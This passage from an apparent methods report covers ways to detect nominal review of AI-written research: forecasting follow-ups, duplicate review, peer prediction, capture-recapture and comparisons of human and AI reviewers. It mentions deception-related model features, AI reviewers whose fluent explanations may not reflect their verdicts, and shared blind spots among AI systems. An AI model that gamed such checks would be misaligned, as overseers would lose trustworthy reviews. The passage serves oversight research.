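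A critical reply, *Scientific Misunderstanding*, objects that Shiffrin and colleagues never distinguish an illusion of understanding from simply being wrong, and that Newton's dice were an isolated case. The objection is fair, but an interviewer can distinguish illusion from error by recording the reviewer's confidence along with the answer. A reviewer who gives a wrong explanation with complete confidence probably won't ask for help next time, whereas one who gives the same explanation but says "I'm not sure about this part" may.

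### Illusions of understanding in AI-assisted science

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI tools make this problem worse. People, including scientists, rely on what others know and easily mistake it for their own knowledge. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, despite learning nothing about it. Other studies found that people overestimate their knowledge after searching the internet, and that students do the same when they answer test questions with AI assistance. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists who treat AI systems as trusted colleagues to make the same mistake.

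They also describe two illusions that affect whole fields. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those their AI tools can test. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, although it reflects its training data and developers. To check for the first illusion, an interviewer can also ask, "Which explanation could none of your tools have tested?" A reviewer of feature 4217 might have run every automated check without considering whether instructed lying resembles uninstructed lying.

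The evidence for the individual illusion comes mostly from members of the public and students, so its size among researchers who review AI-written work is unknown. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful. It argues that people can often, though not always, still comprehend AI-generated results, and that heavy reliance on AI erodes other dimensions of understanding more readily than comprehension. If so, a reviewer who can't explain an AI-written report usually could have understood it with more work.

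*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) shifts the question from researchers to institutions. An institution can accept a well-formed text as an established interpretation even if nobody overestimates their own understanding. Anna may know that she didn't follow the refusal experiment, but her approval still puts its conclusion on the record. Even when a researcher is overconfident, the institution can avoid treating the output as established if it marks it as a candidate lead and preserves its counterexamples and the conditions for withdrawing it. An institution could therefore store the reviewer's answer to "What would overturn this?" next to the approved conclusion, where later readers will find it.

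### Forecasting follow-up experiments

It may take years to find out whether feature 4217 represents intent to deceive, if anyone ever does. But the conclusion has consequences that somebody could test this week. The reviewer can give a probability for each before anyone runs the experiment:

- The feature will still be active in at least 80% of deceptive transcripts when the instruction avoids the word "conceal".
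- It will be active in fewer than 20% of stories with a lying character.
- Switching it off will lower the rate of lying by at least 15 points on new questions.
- All three results will hold in the next version of the model.

A follow-up succeeds if the result supports the conclusion. The thresholds have to be exact, or the reviewer can argue afterwards about what counted. Unlike scoring an explanation on unseen text, this scores the reviewer. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026), a reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, recommends preregistration, the recording of predictions and analysis plans in advance, to expose illusions of understanding. Asking a reviewer for a forecast applies the same idea to the reviewer's verdict.

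Some forecasts are informative before anyone runs an experiment. If a reviewer approved the claim about intent but gives only a 35% chance that the feature will stay inactive in fiction, the forecast conflicts with the approval. The reviewer either did not think about role-play before approving or had doubts and approved anyway.

Running every follow-up would be expensive. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, suggest collecting forecasts for many studies and then repeating a random subset. A reviewer could forecast five follow-ups for each of twenty reports, and the organisation could run a random 25 of the 100. Because the reviewer doesn't know which follow-ups will be run, they have a reason to take every forecast seriously. Someone other than the reviewer should run the experiments, since a reviewer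 who ran them could influence the results.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the follow-up succeeds and 0 if it fails. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose 60% of follow-ups succeed.

| Reviewer's forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
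|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² | 0.33 |
| 60% every time | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² | 0.24 |
| 80% for half of them and 40% for the other half, both correct | ½ × (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) + ½ × (0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4²) | 0.20 |

The score rewards honesty. A reviewer who believes that a follow-up has a 70% chance of succeeding can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.25, which is worse, by saying 90%.

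The second reviewer in the table can score 0.24 without reading any reports, just by knowing the overall share of follow-ups that succeed. An organisation should therefore compare each reviewer's score with the score from predicting this base rate every time. Only the third reviewer can tell stronger findings from weaker ones, which improves the score by just 0.04.

Chance can easily hide such a small difference. With twenty follow-ups, ten of each kind, the third reviewer has about a 22% chance of doing no better than someone who always says 60%. An 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference would require roughly 160 follow-ups, and few reviewers will make that many forecasts in a year.

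### How well experts forecast research results

Forecasts can identify a nominal reviewer only if diligent reviewers forecast better. The longest record of forecasts comes from psychology and other social sciences, where researchers have repeated many published studies and asked colleagues to predict which findings would replicate, or appear again in new data.

Dreber and colleagues gave psychology researchers $100 each to trade contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated. A contract's final price can be read as the estimated probability of replication. Of 41 completed replications, 16 succeeded, and the markets predicted the outcome correctly for 29 (71%). The average answer in a survey taken before trading was right for 23 of 40 (58%). Weighting the survey answers by participants' self-reported expertise lowered this to 20 of 40.

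Someone who predicted that all 41 studies would fail would have been right about 25 of them, or 61%, slightly better than the survey. The market prices still provided some information, since studies with low prices usually failed.

A newer test, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), had weaker results. It covered classic experiments on social psychology and decision-making. The replication rate was 57%, compared with forecasts of 70% from the markets and 65% from the survey. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.43 for the markets and 0.26 for the survey, and the interval for the survey included zero. In earlier studies, the pooled correlations were 0.58 and 0.56 respectively, and forecasters were also too optimistic, by 12 to 14 percentage points.

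The largest effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA that assessed the credibility of social and behavioural science. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, and 151 of the claims (55%) replicated. Someone who gave every claim a 55% chance of replicating would have had a Brier score of about 0.25.

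Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, report SCORE's human forecasts of replicability for 3,000 papers and check them against 37 replications. Prediction markets classified 73% correctly, and groups that held structured discussions classified 68%. With either method, a claim that replicated had a 76% chance of receiving a higher forecast than one that did not. With only 37 replications, the markets' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 85%. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher success rates, 76% and 78%, because it uses the best-performing metric for each method. It also reports that none of SCORE's three automated methods was consistently effective.

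In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) had groups of experts and novices judge whether claims from COVID-19 preprints would replicate, and concluded that expertise may not be necessary for assessing some findings. If novices can forecast a result from its general plausibility, a good forecast does not show that a reviewer understood the experiment.

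Experts did worse at predicting results in AI research, which is closer to the subject of this report. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 researchers who work on language models and related topics descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers from the relevant area judged each of the 45 pairs, wrote down their reasons, and took an average of nine minutes per judgement. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. Using only the best researcher on each topic, whom Wen and colleagues picked after seeing the results, raised accuracy to only 60%.

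Mathematical complexity often misled the experts into preferring the more complex idea when it did not work. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right for 64.4% of the pairs the experts had judged and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Models without this training got about half right. Random answers would have passed only a quarter of the time, because a model had to choose the same idea when the order was reversed.

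Several things weaken the experts' result as evidence against reviewers. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 63%, and Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset. The experts saw only descriptions of ideas, whereas a reviewer of feature 4217 can read transcripts and examine the first results before predicting the next ones. Nobody knows how much this helps. Still, the experiment shows that knowing a field and thinking about a question for nine minutes may not be enough to predict the answer.

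### What a bad forecast can show

If diligent experts forecast badly, a bad forecast is weak evidence of nominal review. Suppose a diligent reviewer predicts follow-ups correctly 60% of the time and a nominal reviewer 50%, and each makes ten predictions. The chance of getting four or fewer right is 38% for the nominal reviewer and 17% for the diligent one. A manager who first thought the two kinds of review equally likely should, after seeing such a result, put the probability of nominal review at only about 69%. If the diligent reviewer is right only half the time, as Wen and colleagues' experts were, the result should not change the manager's estimate.

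Good forecasts are hardly better evidence. If the reviewer got eight or more predictions out of ten right, the same manager would be about 75% confident that the review was real.

The organisation can learn more from forecasts by asking reviewers for their reasons. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that experts were more often right when they were confident, so confidence in a particular prediction can be informative even though a general feeling of understanding is unreliable. A reviewer who gives one follow-up an 85% chance of success and another 30% should be able to explain the difference. "The wording test worries me because the feature fires on the instruction" would be a good reason for the lower forecast, even if the wording test then succeeded. If a reviewer gives every follow-up on every report 80%, the organisation has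 no differences to ask about.

An organisation can also compare forecasts across a team. If ten reviewers forecast the same 25 follow-ups, their average may help it choose which conclusions to test first. Chandrashekar and colleagues see forecasts as a complement to replication, not a substitute for it, and the same caution applies to reviewers' forecasts.

### Answers prepared with an AI system

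Reviewers may get their explanations and forecasts from an AI system. A language model can list a report's weak steps in seconds, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a fairly small model that, after training, picked the better of two research ideas 77.1% of the time. Written answers submitted overnight may therefore reflect the AI system's abilities more than the reviewer's.

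A reviewer who has read a clear AI-written account of the weak steps may sincerely believe they found it obvious, with no intent to cheat. The commentary *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* argues that thinking for oneself is important for detecting illusions of understanding, and that using language models increases the risk of avoidable ones.

A live session limits this, because the reviewer answers without documents or devices and the interviewer chooses each question in response to the last answer. If the reviewer says that random features are the right comparison, the interviewer can ask what would happen if most of them were inactive on the test questions. The comparison would then be unfair, which a reviewer who understands it will see, but one who has only memorised "compare with random features" will probably get stuck. The interviewer can also ask for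 two or three forecasts on the spot, though these will be rougher than forecasts made with time to think.

The protection is only partial, and how much it helps with research reviewers has not been tested. On a video call, a reviewer can read answers from another screen. A well-prepared reviewer may also have learned enough from the AI system to handle new variations. That understanding is useful, but the reviewer may have gained it only after approving the work. Asking for notes made before the verdict helps establish whether the understanding came first.

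Interviews are less useful when the reviewer is an AI system, because it can produce a fluent explanation of almost any report whether or not its verdict depended on the content. Planted errors and altered evidence are better tests of AI reviewers.

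## Comparing independent reviewers without an answer key

An organisation can also learn about its reviewers, without knowing the right verdict, by sending the same report to two of them. In blind duplicate review, neither reviewer sees the other's comments or knows who the other is. If one approves the report on feature 4217 and the other rejects it, then at least one has misjudged the evidence, unless they applied different standards. Comparing their reasons will often show which. If both approve, the organisation learns much less, since two reviewers who approved the report without reading it would also have agreed.

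The organisation can limit the extra work by giving only some reports to a second reviewer. A team that reviews 200 reports a month would need 20 extra reviews to cover a tenth of them.

### Two committees at NeurIPS

The best evidence on how often independent reviewers disagree comes from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers at random into two groups, and at least three people from each group reviewed each selected paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the larger repeat in 2021.

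| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had accepted at random, at the same rates | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| One committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

(Cortes and Lawrence print 25.0% for the disagreement in 2014, but 43 of 166 is 25.9%.)

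The committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had used the other committee. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) calls the two experiments the only direct measurements. Huang also uses public scores to estimate that two committees at ICLR, a similar conference, would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025. This estimate may be too low, because when Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9%, while the actual figure was 26.6% among papers that reached a decision.

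Disagreement on this scale doesn't mean that the reviewers were careless. Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into three parts:

score = quality all reviewers see + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Leaving leniency aside, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Conferences ask whether a paper is novel and important, and competent people differ about that. But the calculation cannot separate a considered opinion from a number somebody typed without reading the paper, because other reviewers share neither. An organisation can reduce disagreement among careful reviewers by asking a narrower question, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

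The committees also agreed less than this model implies. Averaging three reviewers' scores should cancel out some of their private opinions, so the average scores of two committees should have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the correlation the model implies between two single reviewers.

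One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other. Their scores would then seem to show agreement about the paper's quality, but a separate committee would not share that view. Huang suspects the same problem at ICLR, where the public scores are reviewers' final scores after discussion. An organisation that duplicates reviews should therefore record each verdict before the reviewers talk.

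### Why raw agreement misleads

NeurIPS rejects most papers, but many organisations approve nearly everything, which makes agreement between reviewers almost meaningless. Two reviewers who each approve a random 95% of reports will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Two who approve everything without reading it will agree every time. Suppose two careful reviewers both reject the same 3% of reports, and each rejects another 2% that the other approves. They agree on 96%, so a manager who ranked pairs by agreement would rank them below the pair who read nothing.

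The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is 0 for reviewers who agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 for reviewers who always agree. If both approve everything, kappa is undefined, because the formula gives 0 divided by 0. For the two careful reviewers above, the expected agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is 5.5/9.5, or about 0.58.

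In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge criticisms from reviews of scientific papers, and had two scientists judge some of the same criticisms. The two agreed 88.0% of the time on whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for a criticism. But the scientists found the evidence sufficient for nearly all the criticisms, so they would have agreed about 86% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.12.

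Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which is 0.86 for the same judgements. They argue that kappa is misleadingly low when nearly every item falls into one category. AC1 is reasonable for their purpose but poor at detecting nominal review. If two reviewers each approved a random 95% of reports, their AC1 would be about 0.9, which counts as almost perfect agreement on the usual scale, while their kappa would be 0.

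### Subtracting the agreement that needs no reading

Peer prediction scores reviewers by how their reports relate to those of other reviewers, without an answer key. The version most useful here needs reviewers who each handle many reports. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed it in 2013, and Shnayder and colleagues developed it further in 2016. The score is:

agreement on the same report − agreement on different reports

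To measure how much of two reviewers' agreement comes from the content of the reports, an organiser first counts how often they give the same verdict on a report they have both reviewed. The organiser then counts how often the first reviewer's verdict on one report matches the second reviewer's verdict on a different report. These matches don't depend on what a particular report says, so they show how often the two would agree if neither had read anything.

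Suppose the second reviewer approves 90% of reports. The last reviewer in the table reads the reports. The two reviewers agree on approving 87% of reports and rejecting 7%, and each approves another 3% that the other rejects.

| First reviewer | Agreement on the same report | Agreement on different reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Rejects a random 10% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
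| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reads the reports | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

If two reviewers each approve 90% of reports and their verdicts are unrelated, the chance that they agree is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, where the first term is the chance that both approve and the second is the chance that both reject. Rejecting a few reports at random might satisfy a manager who is suspicious of high approval rates, but it does not raise agreement above what chance predicts.

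The score is the numerator of kappa, and its maximum depends on how often the reviewers approve. If two reviewers each approve 90% of the work they review, the score can't exceed 0.18, so 0.12 is fairly good. The NeurIPS committees scored about 0.13 in 2014 and 0.12 in 2021, but their maximums were about 0.39 and 0.35 because they rejected a much larger share of papers.

A reviewer can score 0 because of the other reviewer, so a 0 does not prove nominal review. If Clara reads every report and Anna approves every report, they agree whenever Clara approves, whether or not they are looking at the same report, so both score 0. An organiser should therefore compare each reviewer with several others. If half of Clara's partners approve everything and Clara scores 0.12 with the rest, her average will be 0.06, while Anna's will be 0 whoever her partners are.

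Small samples also make the score unreliable, because it depends mostly on the reports that both reviewers reject, and in the example these make up only 7%. With twenty shared reports, there is a 23% chance that the two reviewers never reject the same one, in which case the score cannot be above zero. Even with fifty, the margin of error is about as large as the score. Like the altered-evidence test, this method suits AI reviewers better than individual people.

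### Rewarding a review that helps to predict another

Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, designed a version for conferences, where each paper has at least three reviewers. After scoring a paper, a reviewer predicts the score that a second reviewer gave it, then sees the third reviewer's score and may revise the prediction. Reviewers do this separately for each criterion, such as correctness or novelty. They earn credits for accurate predictions and for scores that help someone else predict better. They would spend the credits on bids to have their own papers reviewed.

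The reward uses logarithms. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 10% chance that David rejected a report. She learns that Elena rejected it and raises her estimate to 60%. If David did reject it, Elena earns ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.79. If he approved it, she loses ln(0.9/0.4), or about 0.81. If Clara's 60% is accurate, Elena gains about 0.75 on average. But if Elena gave the same verdict on every report, Clara would learn nothing from it, so her estimate would stay at 10% and Elena would earn nothing.

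Srinivasan and Morgenstern prove that reviewing honestly and carefully gives a reviewer the highest expected reward, provided that everyone else does the same. If David and Clara don't read the reports, Elena's careful verdict won't help predict David's, so she has no reason to read them either. The proposal is also theoretical. It addresses reviewers who are unwilling to make an effort or be honest, not those who lack ability, so it could discourage nominal review but would do little about inadequate review.

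Lu and colleagues in 2024 and Xu and colleagues in 2025 extended peer prediction to written reviews. The basic idea is to have a language model estimate how much one review helps predict the text of another. If Elena writes that most of the random features were inactive on the test questions, the model should assign a higher probability to David's review also criticising that comparison. But any two reviews of the same report mention the same subject, and a reviewer could make David's review easier to predict by summarising the abstract. The language model should therefore receive the abstract first, so that Elena gets credit only for what her review adds.

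### When reviewers agree on the wrong thing

All these scores reward reviewers for responding to the same feature of a report, even if that feature isn't the quality of the research. Suppose 10% of reports contain no graph, and two reviewers reject exactly those reports without reading further. They agree 100% of the time when judging the same report and 82% of the time when judging different reports, so they score the difference, 0.18. That is the maximum for reviewers who reject 10% of reports, and it is higher than the 0.12 scored by the pair who read the reports.

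Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown criticise peer prediction because reviewers can coordinate on a superficial cue, and argue that occasional checks by a trusted evaluator may do better. The reviewers don't have to conspire. If short reports tend to fail, a busy reviewer may notice and start rejecting them. Cortes and Lawrence give a similar warning about consistency between committees. If both committees accepted papers according to the number of references, their decisions would be consistent but not correct.

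Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether review scores at NeurIPS in 2014 correlated with later citations. Among 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation. Among rejected papers, higher scores were associated with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations are a rough measure of quality, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to find.

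An organiser can check whether reviewers rely on superficial cues by testing whether a simple rule predicts their verdicts. If report length, the number of graphs and the author's name explain most of the rejections that two reviewers share, the organiser can infer little from their agreement about whether they examined the evidence. An altered-evidence test helps because both versions of a report have the same length and number of graphs, so those cues can't explain a difference in verdicts. The scores are probably most trustworthy when nobody's pay depends on them, since reviewers then have no reason to look for a cue.

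### Estimating error rates from votes alone

With three or more reviewers, you can sometimes estimate how often each one is wrong without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose each reviewer is as likely to be wrong about a sound report as about a faulty one, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which leads to:

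2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first reviewer's accuracy − 1) × (2 × second reviewer's accuracy − 1)

Clara and David agree on 74% of reports, Clara and Elena on 66%, and David and Elena on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying Clara's two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8. Clara's accuracy is therefore 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for David and 70% for Elena. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well, so one has to assume that the reviewers do better than chance.)

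Real reviewers are usually more likely to approve a faulty report than to reject a sound one. Dawid and Skene's method therefore estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. It starts with a guess about which reports are faulty, such as the majority verdict, and works out each reviewer's error rates as if the guess were right. It then uses those rates to make a new guess, giving more weight to the better reviewers, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing.

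The formula depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose Clara is still right 90% of the time, but the other two reviewers are AI systems that run on the same model, are right 70% of the time, and always give the same verdict. The AI reviewers agree with each other on every report and with Clara on 66%. Because they make the same mistakes, the formula now estimates their accuracy at 100% and Clara's at 66%, so the best reviewer appears to be the worst.

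A weaker correlation would cause a smaller error in the same direction. An organisation that uses this method should at least count several copies of one model as a single reviewer. Even then, the method only finds the division of reports that best explains the votes. If every reviewer rejects reports without graphs, it will separate the reports with graphs from those without.

### Estimating how many faults nobody found

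Verdicts contain little information, and reviewers' lists of faults contain more. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Capture-recapture applies the same reasoning to the overlap between two reviewers' lists of faults:

total faults ≈ first list × second list / faults on both lists

For example, in the test of MechEvalAgent, the AI system that checked thirty interpretability studies, human experts found 87 faults and the system found 118, including 67 that the experts also found. The system therefore found 77% of the faults that the experts found. If it also found 77% of the faults they missed, its 118 faults are 77% of the total, which is then about 153 (87 × 118/67). The two lists contain 138 different faults, so the experts and the system would both have missed about 15.

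The overlap also gives detection rates of 77% for the system and 57% (67 of 118) for the human experts, without the need for planted errors.

Chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 142 to 164. The method's assumptions are a bigger source of uncertainty, because several of them fail here.

**Some faults are easier to find than others.** Anyone can spot a missing file, but both reviewers may miss a subtle measurement error. The easy faults make the lists overlap too much, so the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 easy faults, which each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reviewer lists about 90 faults, and about 65 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 125 faults instead of 200.

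The two sides used the same checklist, so neither was likely to record a fault it doesn't cover, such as a missing comparison with a random network. The 153 is therefore at best an estimate of failed checklist items, and the research probably has more faults than that. Two evaluators can also fail the same item for different reasons. In one study, the human expert wrote only that the justification was insufficient, while the system pointed to a specific result that contradicted the claim. Counting such pairs as one fault increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further.

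The 51 faults that only the system reported are unconfirmed, and some may be false alarms. If 20 were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 153 to 127.

People and AI systems may be good at different things. Bai and colleagues report that the faults only humans found tended to involve interpretation and scope, while the system did better at checks that require running code. Such differences reduce the overlap between their findings, which makes the estimate of total faults too high. Suppose the system finds 80% of 100 coding faults and 40% of 100 interpretive ones, and the humans do the reverse. The formula would then give a total of 225 faults instead of 200.

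The paper's own figures are also a problem. If the system found about 137 extra faults, as the average in the appendix implies, the estimate would be 265.

The figure of 153 is more likely to underestimate than overestimate the total number of problems in the thirty studies, mainly because the checklist leaves out so much. It could be too high or too low as an estimate of failed checklist items.

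An organisation can do roughly the same with two reviews of one report. If one reviewer lists six faults, the other lists five, and two faults appear on both lists, the formula estimates 15 faults in total, of which the reviewers have found nine. A third reviewer would then be worthwhile. If the lists share no faults, the formula gives no estimate, but the reviewers have probably missed a good deal. The reviewers should record every fault they notice, not only the most serious, and someone should confirm that the faults are real before counting them. A nominal reviewer who lists no faults contributes nothing to the estimate.

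### How far human and AI reviewers overlap

Whether reviewers make different mistakes therefore matters to all these methods. Kim and colleagues have the most detailed evidence about what different reviewers notice. They collected the published reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and added reviews of the same manuscripts by three AI systems built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers could read the supplementary files, run code and search the web, but could not open the publishers' sites.

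Kim and colleagues then divided the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Forty-five scientists with suitable expertise spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
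| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2 was significantly better than the best human. The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers, because Kim and colleagues told them to list at most five criticisms and support each with quotations, whereas the human reviewers had no limit and often included small points. The survey also labelled the AI reviewers as AI, which may have affected the scientists' opinions in either direction.

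To measure overlap, Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. A pair matched if both criticisms concerned the same part of the paper and made the same objection. "Figure 2 has no error bars" and "the colours in Figure 2 are hard to distinguish" would not match. There were too many pairs for people to read, so GPT-5.4 did the matching. On a test set of 164 pairs, it recognised 87.1% of the true matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. Kim and colleagues corrected the results for these errors.

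| | Two humans | A human and an AI | Two different AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs, corrected | 3.4% | 5.1% | 20.9% |
| 95% interval | 0.0–7.7% | 0.3–9.0% | 16.2–25.4% |
| Matching pairs, uncorrected | 6.0% | 7.5% | 20.7% |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 3.1% for two humans and 21.0% for two AIs.)

The corrected figures suggest that two AI reviewers overlap about six times as much as two humans, but that ratio depends heavily on an untested assumption. The test set contained no pairs of human criticisms, so the correction assumes that GPT-5.4 makes errors on them at the same rate as on the pairs it was tested on. If it wrongly matched 1% of human pairs instead of 3.2%, the corrected overlap between two humans would be nearly 6%.

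The limit of five criticisms also makes the AI reviewers look more alike. If two reviewers each list nine criticisms and share two, only 2.5% of the 81 possible pairs of criticisms match, although each reviewer repeats 22% of the other's list. With shorter lists, the same degree of overlap produces a higher percentage of matching pairs. The human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and the AI reviews 4.2. A typical AI criticism therefore had about 0.9 matches in another AI's review (20.9% of 4.2), roughly three times the 0.3 matches a typical human criticism had in another human's. Part of this remaining gap may exist because the AI reviewers had to choose their most important points, on which reviewers are more likely to agree.

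Another measure of overlap is the share of one human reviewer's criticisms that a second reviewer also made. A second human made 25.8% of them and a single AI reviewer made 27.1%, so by this measure an AI reviewer resembles a human about as much as another human does. The AI reviewers noticed the same part of the paper more often than a second human did (64.2% against 43.8%), but often raised a different objection to it. Three AI reviewers together raised 46.3% of a human's criticisms.

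Kim and colleagues compared panels of three reviewers on 53 papers with complete data. They counted the criticisms that only one panel member raised and that the scientists judged correct, significant and well supported. Panels of three humans produced 3.9 of these per paper, and replacing one human with an AI did not change that number. Replacing two humans lowered it to 3.5, and replacing all three lowered it to 1.8.

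Kim and colleagues also report that the AI panels raised 3.1 "distinct issues" per paper, against 11.5 for human panels, but these figures exclude any issue that two or three members raised. Counting each shared issue once would add roughly three to five to the AI panel's total and five to seven to the human panel's, which would still be more than twice as large.

The study suggests that human reviewers provide more varied criticism, but criticism can also vary because reviewers pick on different trivial points. The study did not directly test whether reviewers share mistakes, and two AI reviewers may make the same criticism because both have correctly identified the paper's main weakness.

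### Testing for shared blind spots

To find out whether reviewers have the same blind spots, an organiser needs to know which errors all of them missed, and this usually requires planting errors. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 40 of 100 planted errors. If their misses are independent, about 16 errors will get past both. If 32 get past both, adding the second reviewer has reduced the number of undetected errors from 40 to only 32, and the organiser should probably spend the money on a different kind of reviewer.

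There is some evidence that AI reviewers share blind spots, such as the deletions that every system missed in Litvak's test. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues also noticed recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. In 54 comments, they complained that an AI reviewer lacked knowledge of what was normal in the field. For example, one AI reviewer criticised a particle physics paper from CERN for not publishing its full analysis settings, which research groups there normally keep internal. In 37 comments, the AI reviewer claimed that something was missing when it was in the paper.

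These are mostly false alarms, which waste time but do not let a wrong conclusion through. The AI reviewers also noticed things that humans missed. One found that a paper's equations did not clearly match its code, and the scientist assessing this criticism admitted that they rarely check code because it takes so long. A human and an AI reviewer may therefore work better together than two of either kind, even if neither is particularly good alone.

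Shared blind spots are more serious when AI systems also do the research. Human science can work without every researcher having excellent judgement because different groups work separately, make different mistakes and criticise one another, so one laboratory's error will often reach somebody who does not share it. If one model or a few closely related ones did most of the work in a field, the same error could appear in many laboratories at once, and AI reviewers might accept it for the same reason the AI authors made it.

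Such errors would also be hard to isolate. An agent that writes the code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgements about what to plot, how to organise the data and which patterns deserve attention. A reviewer cannot check all of these separately. The errors could also become more common as AI systems take on research that people understand less well, because human feedback may become a less reliable way to train the systems' judgement.

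This argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how large the effect is. Kim and colleagues studied AI systems as reviewers, not as researchers, and their three models came from different companies. Human researchers also share errors. Nearly all physicists once believed in the aether, and most of the medical reviewers in the 1998 experiment overlooked the same unsupported conclusion. The concern is most convincing when the author and the reviewer run on the same model.

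Using models from different companies may help, but the high overlap between the three in Kim and colleagues' study suggests that this is not enough. Giving reviewers different tasks may help more. One could rerun the experiment from the raw data without seeing the report, another could look only for rival explanations, and a human specialist could judge whether the methods are normal for the field. For the refusal experiment, a second reviewer who recalculates the percentages would add almost nothing to Boris's review, but one told to read fifty of the model's answers would notice if they were garbled.

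## Reviewing a sample again in depth

The most direct way to find out whether approved conclusions deserved approval is to review some of them again thoroughly. An organiser picks approved conclusions at random and gives them to an adjudicator, a person or panel with more time, access and expertise than the first reviewer had. The adjudicator examines each one without knowing the first verdict, and the organiser counts those that should not have passed. The organisation does not have to wait for faults to surface, but this test takes the most work because every item needs a full review.

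### Who adjudicates

The adjudicator should have done the same kind of research and should not work for the author or the first reviewer. For the report on feature 4217, a good choice would be someone from another team who has trained sparse autoencoders and knows how they can mislead.

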